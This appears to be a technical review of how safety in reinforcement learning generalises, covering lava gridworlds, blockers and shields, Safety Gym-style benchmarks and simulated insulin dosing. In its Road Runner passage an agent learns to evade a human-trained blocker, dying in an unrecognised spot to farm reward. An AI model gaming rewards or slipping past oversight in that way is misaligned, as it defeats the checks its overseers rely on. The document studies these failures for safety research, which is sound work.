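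The paper plots the rates without printing the numbers. For the grids that the agent uncovers as it moves, the catastrophe axis runs to about 9 per cent and the solve axis to about 75 per cent. In the appendix, which adds more methods and the fully visible grids, the axes reach about 12 and 90 per cent. If the network solved at most three quarters of the partly hidden grids and had a catastrophe on fewer than one in ten, most of its failures were timeouts. There were still far too many catastrophes for a hazard the agent had met throughout training.

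Agents solved a larger share of grids when they could see the whole map, but their catastrophe rate stayed about the same. This would be expected if the catastrophes happened because agents failed to act on what they saw. Even the three-cell-wide view always includes the neighbouring cells, so an agent about to step into lava can already see it. The rest of the map helps only with finding the goal.

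A shortage of lava examples is also an unlikely explanation. In a 5 × 5 grid with no walls, there are only 80 ways to stand next to a lava cell, and 1,000 random layouts put lava in each cell about 40 times. That would be plenty of practice for an agent learning "don't step onto lava" as a separate rule. But the network learned one value for each action from the whole picture, including the goal and the walls. Even without walls, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place the agent, the goal and the lava, and 1,000 layouts cover about 7 per cent of them. A new combination could give the wrong action the highest value.

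### Averaging nine networks

Kenton and colleagues tried to reduce the catastrophes with an ensemble, a group of networks that make each decision together. They trained nine Q-networks independently, each from different starting weights. On a test grid the agent averages their estimates for every action and takes the action with the highest average:

$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} Q_i(s,a)$$

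Here Q_i(s, a) is the return that network i predicts for action a in state s. Suppose eight networks predict a return of −0.9 for a step into lava and the ninth mistakenly predicts +0.9. The ninth network alone would probably take the step, but the average is −0.7, so the ensemble avoids it. Kenton and colleagues show a real case in which one of the nine networks would have moved left into the lava but the ensemble did not.

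Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. All nine fit the training grids, so their outputs tend to match there, but different starting weights can lead to different outputs where the training grids don't determine the answer. If lava had always been on the right in training and all nine had learned to avoid the right-hand columns, their average would have made the same mistake.

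### A classifier that blocks dangerous moves

Their other main remedy was a blocker, a second network that checks each action before the agent takes it. It is a simple kind of shield, a component outside the policy that stops or replaces unsafe actions. It works as follows:

1. During training, the system stores every state and action, with a label for whether a catastrophe followed.
2. After the agent has finished training, the blocker learns from these labels to predict the probability that an action is catastrophic.
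3. On a new grid, the blocker checks the agent's preferred action. If the predicted probability is above 50 per cent, the agent has to try its next choice.
4. If no action passes, the episode ends.

Although the blocker learns from the same grids as the agent, it still helps, probably because its task is easier, since whether the next cell is lava doesn't depend on where the goal is. Its data also includes the catastrophes from early training, whereas the Q-network replays only its latest 10,000 steps, which may not include them.

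Most of the modified agents met fewer catastrophes than the plain network, even with few training grids, but none of the modifications eliminated catastrophes. In the workshop version of the paper, the agent with only a blocker solved fewer unseen grids than the plain one when trained on more than 100 grids, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. OATML (2019), the Oxford machine learning group behind the work, reported in a post on the later version that the modifications did not harm the solve rate.

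### Where the blocker came from

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had built such a blocker to protect agents that were still learning. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched an agent play an Atari game and replaced every catastrophic action it attempted with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. A network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

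The games had no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined one for each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong, it also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

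For comparison, they trained agents with a penalty but no blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty well above the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no gain could offset a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate never settled at zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the blocker protected it. They compared an agent that kept learning with a frozen one. They also compared an agent that sampled its actions at random from the policy with one that always took the most probable action.

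| Attempted catastrophes per 100 episodes | Still learning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Takes the most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

The attempts fell only when learning stopped, which suggests the cause was the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The zero in the table is encouraging for designers who freeze a policy before deployment, but it was measured on the same game the agent had trained on.

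Blocking worked less well in Road Runner. Agents in this game can earn more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The blocker had apparently not learned to recognise a death there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its training data and retrained it, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

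Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the blocker after training, when the agent could no longer learn to get round it. They also avoided most of the human labour by taking their labels from a simulator. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 of them took a little over four hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). Once an agent has learned to avoid the zone, only one observation in 100,000 is a catastrophe, and the same work would take 110 days.

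### CoinRun, where the danger begins earlier

In the grids, a single check before each move is enough to avoid catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues likewise chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Checking one move ahead is not enough in CoinRun, because an agent can land in lava about five steps after it jumps.

Kenton and colleagues trained agents on between 10 and 200 CoinRun levels with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. This time, averaging across an ensemble of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes on unseen levels.

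They attribute the difficulty to the delay between the mistake and the landing. OATML adds that averaging may itself do harm in a game with momentum. One agent may plan a long jump from the edge of a platform, while another plans two short hops. Either plan can work, but an ensemble that begins one and switches to the other may land in the gap. This cannot happen in the grid, where each move finishes before the next begins.

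The rewards suggest another explanation, since lava and running out of time both cost 5 points. In the grid a timeout cost nothing, so a doubtful agent had a reason to hold back. In CoinRun it may have had none. If a jump ends in lava with probability p and otherwise leads to the coin, which pays 5, it is worth

$$5(1-p) - 5p = 5 - 10p$$

and waiting for the clock to run out is worth −5. Jumping is better for every p below 1. Even a jump that fails 99 times in 100 is worth −4.9.

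Discounting changes this somewhat, because the timeout comes later than the lava. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps left, the penalty for a timeout counts for only about 0.03, and the agent should refuse jumps that are more likely to fail than not. But any extra caution comes from the discount rate and the time remaining, because the reward itself doesn't penalise lava more than a timeout.

So the CoinRun result is rather weak evidence about catastrophe penalties. The agents trained to avoid failure in general, but the evaluation counted only one kind of failure. Averaging five agents is unlikely to create a preference for timeouts that none of them had reason to learn. Repeating the experiment with a timeout reward of 0 would help show how much of the null result comes from the long jumps and how much from the rewards.

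### Predicting a catastrophe

The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. If the five agents disagree about how promising a situation is, it may be unfamiliar to them. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean and standard deviation of the agents' value estimates into a warning score, intending that a human would be called in when it was high. They tested whether the score could predict a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten steps on 1,000 unseen levels.

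Including the disagreement clearly improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. The improvement was smaller for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on 200 levels. In every case, a catastrophe was much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

The most accurate warnings in this game come too late to help. One step before landing, the agent is already in the air, and even a human player could not steer it away. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, about five steps earlier, when prediction is harder. A late warning would be more useful in a machine that can brake at any moment.

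### Shields that know the new layout

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) takes up the problem of changed layouts that Leike and colleagues posed, using new grids and a shield outside the policy. Dyna-Q stores a value for each action in each cell and a record of where each action led, which it uses for simulated practice. The agent trains on one grid, where it receives 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 per step. In the test, new obstacles block the route it has learned.

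The agent observes only its own coordinates, so it cannot detect the obstacles. However strongly the penalty discouraged collisions in training, the agent can only repeat the route it learned, and without a shield it collides. A simple shield that replaces each unsafe move with "stop" prevents the collision but leaves the agent stuck in front of the obstacle for ever.

The predictive shield also checks whether the agent's plan stays safe over the next N steps. If not, it copies the values for the nearby cells, simulates many short moves using only safe actions, updates the copy, and uses it to pick an action. The agent still got stuck in a loop with N = 0, but found a way round with N = 1. With N = 1, its routes from several starting points were about 6 per cent longer than the best possible.

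In another grid, a gate that was open in training stays shut until the third step, and the plain agent ran into it. With N = 1, the shielded agent started a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and arrived four steps before an agent that had retrained on the new grid. The agent with the simple shield did slightly better still by waiting at the gate, but it would have kept waiting for as long as the gate stayed shut.

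Jin and colleagues prove that their shielded agent never violates the safety constraints if it starts from a safe position. The proof assumes that someone gives the shield a correct model of what is safe in the current grid and a safe fallback action. The guarantee extends to a new layout because the shield receives information about that layout, and the −50 in training contributes nothing to it. Kenton and colleagues' blocker needs no such information, but it can be wrong.

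Another option is to let the agent keep learning after deployment, which Kenton and colleagues left to future work. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues study agents, such as a car adapting to a new city, that use varied past experience to learn a task in a new situation without a catastrophic failure. They describe learning without such failures as exceptionally difficult, but expect prior experience to make it much easier.

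### Would richer training have helped?

An experiment with one training layout can show whether an agent has memorised a route and whether it fails by stopping or by entering the lava, but not what the same algorithm would have learned from varied layouts. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chiyuan Zhang and others, 2018), which Kenton and colleagues cite, reports that agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 of them. That is ten times the largest number of training layouts in the lava-grid experiments, but the study did not measure safety.

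The variety of the layouts may matter more than their number. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that PPO trained on one layout succeeded in 34.3 per cent of tests. Adding a second, structurally different layout raised this to 57.9 per cent with the same amount of training. Adding three congested layouts to the first, instead of the structurally different one, gave 9.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single seed, so some of these differences may be luck. The figures also measure success rather than catastrophes.

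Recent driving experiments count catastrophes on unfamiliar maps, but they compare training methods rather than numbers of training maps. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), an agent trained with the Lagrangian method had a catastrophe in 30 per cent of episodes on unseen maps at the "Easy" setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and in 41 per cent at "Medium". Adding a danger signal from a model that links images with text cut the Medium rate to 26 per cent but raised the Easy rate to 35 per cent. The improvement may not be reliable, because *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested the same method and found no detectable difference at Medium, more catastrophes at Easy and fewer at "Hard".

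A low catastrophe rate in these experiments can also be misleading. On the unseen maps of a racing task, the Lagrangian agent in *Seeing Before Colliding* had a catastrophe rate of only 2 per cent, but it hardly moved, and its average return was about 0.1, compared with about 40 in training. This is the kind of graceful failure that Kenton and colleagues wanted from their agents, but it is safe only in environments where an agent can stand still without causing a catastrophe.

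*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest sign that better training helps on small grids. It uses a curriculum, which chooses the training layouts as the agent improves. The trained agent solved nearly all of 1,000 unseen grids. But a solve rate of 99 per cent would still leave ten failures in a thousand, and the solve rate alone doesn't show whether the agent timed out or walked into a hazard when it failed.

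## Safety Gym and other benchmarks with randomised layouts

An agent trained on a fixed set of maps, even a thousand, can memorise features of those maps. Ray and colleagues made this much harder in Safety Gym, their 2019 robot benchmark, by randomising the layout for every episode. They did so because agents could do well on many earlier benchmarks with little or no generalisation.

In each episode a robot has 1,000 steps in a cluttered arena to complete a task as often as it can. The simplest robot, Point, turns and drives on a flat plane. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three joint controls each. In the Goal task the robot drives to a marked circle, in Button it presses a highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box into a circle. After each success a new target appears, and the rest of the layout stays as it was. Five kinds of object can make the task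 unsafe:

| Element | What it is | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground that the robot can drive through | Entering it |
| Vase | A small, fragile block | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | A button that is not the current target | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does any of these things and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine pairs of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so 18 of the 27 environments are constrained. According to its documentation, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, which comes from Safety Gym, scatters eight hazards and one vase uniformly over a square three units wide at level 1, and ten hazards and ten vases over a square four units wide at level 2. Hitting the level 1 vase has no cost.

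Because hazards can appear anywhere, an agent that followed a rule such as "avoid columns 4 and 5" would soon accumulate a large cost. Random placement therefore removes the ambiguity between avoiding hazards and avoiding particular places. Other regularities remain, however. For example, Level 1 always has eight hazards and the sensors always report them in the same way, so training doesn't discourage a rule that depends on either.

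Ray and colleagues set aside no test layouts, but the costs they recorded during training still measure how each policy performed on new layouts from the same distribution. Each episode had a new layout, and the algorithms ran the current policy for a batch of 30 or 60 episodes and recorded its cost before using the batch to update the policy. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo trained for 100,000 episodes.

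### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Neither algorithm uses the cost in training. Ray and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian version of each, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and others introduced in 2017.

CPO tries to respect the limit at every update instead of adjusting a weight from one update to the next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a later benchmark, write the problem it solves as

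$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here π_k is the current policy and π is the new one. A_r(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings in state s than the current policy gets there on average, and A_c(s, a) is the same for cost. The averages use the states that the current policy visited and the actions that the new policy would choose there. J_c is the discounted total cost, and the last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one. CPO approximates these expressions with simpler functions and solves the resulting problem directly, which gives it a new penalty weight at each update.

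Suppose the current cost is 30, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is then 100, so the new policy must lower the cost by an average of 0.05 per step. An error of 0.02 in that average would shift the predicted total by 2. Small approximation errors can therefore leave the policy well above the limit even when CPO's estimate is within it.

With the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode, Ray and colleagues report three measures, each relative to what unconstrained PPO reached in the same environment:

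- *Normalised return* is the agent's average return divided by PPO's.
- *Constraint violation* is the excess over the limit, max(0, J_c − 25), divided by PPO's excess.
- *Cost rate* is the share of all training steps that were unsafe, divided by PPO's share.

If PPO averages 75 unsafe steps per episode, a violation of 0.026 corresponds to 26.3 unsafe steps and a violation of 0.593 to about 55. These are the averages over the 18 environments, with three seeds in each:

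| Algorithm | Normalised return | Constraint violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. Their small remaining violations may partly result from how violations are measured. A run that ends at 20 unsafe steps counts as zero violation, so it can't offset a run that ends at 30, even though the two average 25, which is the limit.

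CPO failed to stay within the limit in almost every environment, which contradicted the 2017 paper. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the ones others used to test CPO. They also tuned all the algorithms by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version used, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to CPO.

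The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of only 0.021, but its normalised return was 0.0. Unconstrained agents learned to walk, but the constrained ones mostly did not. A robot that barely moves has little opportunity to hit anything, so the low violation is poor evidence that the constrained agents learned to avoid collisions.

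The results for Point are better evidence. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 56 per cent of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014, so the robot was moving between targets and still came close to the limit on new layouts. This is a success on a same-distribution test, and it required the network to learn something about hazards. But across all three robots, TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 51 per cent of PPO's at level 1 to 15 per cent at level 2, where the arenas were more crowded.

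### Unsafe steps and catastrophes

An average cost of 25 does not show the catastrophe rate, because it is compatible with unsafe steps in anything from 2.5 to 100 per cent of episodes. The cost also counts steps rather than events, so a single slow drive across a hazard can add as much to it as 25 separate collisions.

An unsafe step does not end the episode. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists only the time limit as an ending for the Goal task, so a robot can cut through a hazard, incur a cost and carry on collecting reward. Letting the robot continue gives it practice in recovering, but it is an odd way to model a disaster.

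These are budget tasks rather than binary ones under Sun and colleagues' distinction. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, as designed around budgets for expected total cost. To test a survival constraint there, it had to convert the limit d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), which is 0.25 when d is 25 and γ is 0.99.

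Most of these events are too minor to be called catastrophes. Pressing the wrong button is a nuisance. Hitting a gremlin could represent hitting a person, but it adds the same 1 to the cost as brushing against a vase. The experiments are still relevant because an agent would also need to notice obstacles and steer round them to avoid a catastrophe.

The bigger difficulty is that the pressure to avoid hazards disappears once the cost falls below the limit of 25. If a trained robot enters hazards for 20 steps per episode, it may be unable to avoid them, or it may be able to avoid them but have no incentive to. The final score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a limit at or near zero.

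### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

Safety Gym was mainly a benchmark for safe exploration, or avoiding harm while the agent is still learning. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues expected developers to increasingly train agents in the real world, where accidents during training do real damage. They therefore used the cost rate, which counts every unsafe step from the first episode to the last.

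An agent can have a low cost rate over training and still end with an unsafe policy. Suppose two agents each train for 10,000 episodes. One has 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first 2,000 episodes and none afterwards, and the other has 20 unsafe steps in every episode. Both have a total of 200,000 unsafe steps and a cost rate of 0.02, below the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit, but only the first agent's final policy avoids hazards completely.

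The trained policy matters most for judging whether avoidance generalises. Safer training can make that policy less safe, since an agent that meets few hazards in training has few examples to learn from. Readers of a safety score therefore need to know whether it covers training, the trained policy, or both.

### Later benchmarks

Four later benchmarks build on this design. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software and was released with 16 algorithms. *GUARD* (Zhao and colleagues) extends the design to 72 test suites. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) moved the problem into the Doom game engine, where the agent sees only a first-person image. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster simulator that runs on graphics processors.

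| Benchmark | What it adds | Cost limit | When it measures cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | More robots, speed limits, camera images | 25 | After training, with some analysis of costs during it |
| GUARD | Drones, robot arms, hazards that chase the robot | 0 | At the end of training and over the whole of it |
| HASARD | Six first-person tasks with changing scenery | Adjustable, with a default for each task | Over the last ten measurements in training |
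| CRAX | Very fast simulation, new limits on posture and gait | 25 | After training, over 128 episodes |

None of the four uses held-out layouts in its main experiments. In the tasks with randomly placed hazards, as in Safety Gym, a cost measured at the end still comes from layouts new to the agent. All four therefore test, at most, whether safety generalises to new layouts from the same distribution as those used in training.

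The difficulty levels in these benchmarks would make natural tests of how a policy handles conditions that differ from its training. In HASARD's Armament Burden, for instance, level 3 has acid pits that level 1 lacks. A researcher could freeze a policy trained at level 1 and run it at level 3, but the main experiments train a new agent for each level or let the agent keep learning as the levels rise. OpenAI had listed distributional shift as an open problem in 2019.

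### How often current methods meet the limit

Ji and colleagues report that on 20 navigation tasks with the fewest hazards, unconstrained PPO's cost ranged from 1.3 to 33 times the limit. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 tasks and CPO on 8. In some of those successes, the robot again did very little. For example, with the Doggo robot on the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had zero cost but only 5 per cent of PPO's return.

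The algorithms did better on tasks that limit only a robot's speed, which have no obstacles to arrange. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost on these tasks within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost over six speed tasks was 0.98 times the limit, but its cost on the humanoid robot was 2.38 times the limit.

Whether PPO-Lagrangian stays within the limit also depends on the implementation. On the Goal task with Point, the version that Ji and colleagues wrote ended at 1.5 times the limit, while OpenAI's original code ended at 0.77 times.

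CRAX has 24 environments, made up of eight tasks at three levels each. PPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the cost limit in 23. Two newer methods traded some of this safety for reward. FOCOPS, which restricts each policy update much as CPO does, met the limit in 20 environments, and P3O, which increases a penalty when the agent breaks the constraint, met it in 17. P3O earned the highest return of any safe method in eight environments, and PPO-Lagrangian did so in only two. Unconstrained PPO met the limit in three environments without any information about cost, so meeting the limit does not always show that the agent learned to avoid cost.

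An agent can avoid most hazards and still reach almost as many targets. In one episode of CRAX's easiest Goal task, an agent trained with PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 targets. An agent trained with CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing constraint violations, went round most of the hazards and reached 31.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that two established algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned higher returns than its own method on two older Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Goal and Button, but neither found a policy that met the limit of 25.

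Small differences in these rankings may be noise. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated the easiest CRAX tasks with many seeds, they found that the 95 per cent confidence interval on the final score was about ±40 per cent with three seeds and ±22 per cent with five. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, although averaging over 18 environments would have reduced the noise somewhat.

### Learning from images

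Safety Gym's sensors sort objects by kind before the policy receives the readings, whereas an agent using a camera has to learn what a hazard looks like. On five of the eight CRAX tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even unconstrained PPO. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it did with direct sensor readings, and the constrained methods met the limit less reliably. The gap was widest when the camera showed the robot from outside.

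HASARD's tasks are easier, since ordinary algorithms can learn to earn high rewards from its images. The strongest constrained method was PPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with the steadier control of λ that Achiam had recommended. In Volcanic Venture, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items and incurs a cost for standing on lava, which it can survive. PPO's average cost was between 173 and 348 depending on the level, and PPO-PID reduced it to about 50 on each. Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that the agent can avoid all cost, but PPO-PID learned to stand on lava about as much as the limit allowed.

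Their curriculum experiment shows the same thing. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and should avoid poison. An agent trained only on the hardest level earned a reward of 6.65 with a cost of 3.89. Another, trained for the same number of steps but moved up through the three levels, earned 18.82 with a cost of 4.90. The second agent picked up more poison because it had become less timid and used more of its cost allowance, so the first agent's lower cost did not reflect greater skill.

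### Aiming for zero

GUARD sets the target cost to zero for every constrained method. The cost can never be below this limit, so the Lagrangian method never lowers its multiplier λ. Under a positive limit, λ can fall far enough that the agent goes back into the hazards.

Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely reached zero violations. No violations were allowed, so the remaining unsafe steps probably come from errors in what the networks learned and from the randomness with which these policies choose actions. Zhao and colleagues also found that Lagrangian methods lost a lot of reward on robots with many joints, as one would expect from a penalty that never falls.

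GUARD also includes shields. One of them, the safety layer, corrects each action just before the robot carries it out. It looks for the nearest action that it predicts to be safe:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a^{\text{pref}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{\text{now}}+g(s)^{\top}a\le d$$

Here a^pref is the action the policy outputs before the layer adjusts it, c_now is the current cost, and g(s) is a network's estimate of how much each part of the action will add to the cost. Suppose the policy outputs full throttle, 1.0, the current cost is 0, each unit of throttle adds 0.5, and the cost limit is 0.2. The layer then reduces the throttle to 0.4.

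The formula assumes that cost changes in proportion to the action. This worked well for the drone and a three-jointed arm but badly for Ant, a four-legged robot whose movements are far from proportional to its commands. The difference between robots may explain why the paper's overview ranks the shields ahead of the Lagrangian methods at reducing cost, while its comparison of four selected suites ranks them behind. The shields also leave the first third of training unconstrained to collect the data they need. They might be acceptable when safety is needed only after training in a simulator, but they don't make exploration safe.

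In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced eight fixed hazards with eight "ghosts" that move towards the robot. They report that most algorithms learned safer behaviour with the ghosts. But they divide each algorithm's cost by the cost of unconstrained TRPO, which rose considerably when the hazards began to move. If TRPO's cost doubles and another algorithm's cost rises by half, the second algorithm's relative cost falls by a quarter, although it causes more harm than before. Zhao and colleagues also trained new agents for the ghosts, so the result doesn't show how an agent that learned to avoid fixed hazards would cope with moving ones.

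*SB-TRPO* (2025) aims at hard constraints on Safety-Gymnasium and reports each method's safety probability, which is closer to a catastrophe rate than average cost is. A method is eligible for best reward only if its safety probability is at least 50 per cent. That threshold is low for catastrophes, and it suggests that many methods are far from a catastrophe rate of zero.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) instead puts a filter between the agent and the environment, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the return. Even an approximate filter greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training if it was permissive enough, and the agents matched or beat constrained methods on performance. This is the strongest of these results for safe exploration, but it applies to the agent and the filter together. An agent whose filter catches every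 mistake may never learn to avoid the mistakes itself, so a lack of violations during training does not justify removing the filter at deployment.

Showing that a policy's catastrophe rate is zero, or nearly zero, would also take far more testing than these benchmarks do. CRAX evaluates over 128 episodes. If a policy completed all of them without an unsafe step, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its catastrophe rate is below 2.3 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million clean episodes, or 3 billion steps if each episode lasts 1,000. The simulation alone would take nearly two days at 20,000 steps a second, the fastest speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium. It would take about 50 minutes at the speed of CRAX's Goal task, which runs at about a million steps a second.

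## Tests under changed hazard placement, dynamics and patients

Safety Gym and the benchmarks that followed it test an agent on layouts generated by the same process as its training layouts. Kwon and colleagues instead changed the conditions between training and testing, using simulated diabetes patients. The harm is always blood glucose that is too low or too high, but patients respond differently to insulin, which lowers glucose, and to food, which raises it.

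### Trained on one patient, tested on nine others

The simulator contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. In type 1 the body makes no insulin, while in type 2 it makes some but responds to it weakly. Every five minutes the agent receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time since the last meal. It then recommends an insulin dose and a meal, either of which can be zero. It never receives the patient's insulin sensitivity or food absorption rate.

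The simulator itself blocks some dangerous recommendations. For example, it withholds insulin when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and enforces an hour's gap between doses. Any failures therefore happen despite these checks.

Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms, with a separate policy for each combination of diabetes type and age group. They trained each policy on a single patient, in episodes of one simulated day, then froze it and ran it on nine other patients for seven days at a time.

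They report two clinical measures. *Time in range* is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *Risk Index* is the average over time of a score that depends on the glucose level G:

$$r(G) = 10\,\Big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\Big]^2$$

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the safe range. Outside that range it rises faster on the low side, where the danger is more immediate, reaching about 18.5 at 16 mg/dL below the range compared with about 11 at 16 mg/dL above it.

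| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk Index, training patient | Risk Index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
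| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give two example safety requirements, a time in range above 80 per cent and a Risk Index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both on the training patient, but none met either on the unseen patients. For PPO-Lagrangian, the drop of ten percentage points in time in range means an unseen patient spends about 2.4 more hours a day outside the safe range.

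PCPO is the only algorithm that did no worse on unseen patients, but it was by far the most dangerous on both the training patient and the unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues warned that a small gap between training and test performance does not indicate safety. Among the other seven algorithms, those that did best on the training patient mostly still did best on unseen patients, but their performance also tended to fall the most. CUP and FOCOPS, which had the highest times in range in training, fell by about 12 and 13 points, while RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest, fell by about 9 and 8.

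Neither measure shows how often catastrophes occurred. Time in range counts a mild high the same as a severe low, which the study defines as below 54 mg/dL. The Risk Index distinguishes between them, but because it is an average, it can't show whether the extra risk came from a few emergencies or many small excursions. The longer test episodes could also explain some of the gap if the figures for the training patient come from one-day runs.

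Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, like training on a single map in the lava world. Kwon and colleagues chose one patient because patient data are scarce. They also argue that this stops the agent from memorising many different physiologies and forces it to learn general dynamics. The second reason is hard to accept, because when the agent trains on only one patient, a dosing rule that suits only that patient earns as much reward as one that would suit everyone. The experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be after training on more patients, such as five per group.

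### A cost that includes more than harm

The cost function in this study measures the burden of treatment as well as harm. It penalises the agent for lows and highs in the glucose forecast for the next two hours, with heavier penalties for lows. It also penalises frequent interventions and exceeding a daily cap on meals and doses, because constant corrections are hard on patients.

Two policies could keep a patient's glucose on exactly the same path and still have different costs if one used more doses. An agent can also lower its cost by recommending fewer doses, even when another would help. Kwon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting clinical outcomes instead of cost, and checked that the Risk Index rises with accumulated cost. Their results show that unseen patients fared worse, but not how far each policy exceeded the cost limit it was trained under.

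### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues' blocker, described earlier, classified single moves, whereas this shield predicts how each action would affect glucose for some time afterwards. At each decision it works as follows:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most probable and pairs each with every possible meal size.
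2. A forecasting model predicts the patient's glucose after each combination. (Kwon and colleagues tested the model on forecasts of up to two hours.)
3. The shield flags a combination if the lowest predicted value is under 80 mg/dL, or if the highest is above a threshold set somewhat below 180.
4. It lowers the probability of the flagged combinations, and the agent draws its action from the adjusted probabilities.

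In symbols, the shielded policy is

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}$$

where M(s, a) is negative for a flagged action. Suppose the policy gives a large dose 60 per cent, a small dose 30 per cent and no dose 10 per cent, and the shield flags the large dose with M = −3. The three probabilities become about 7, 70 and 23 per cent. The large dose is now unlikely but still possible.

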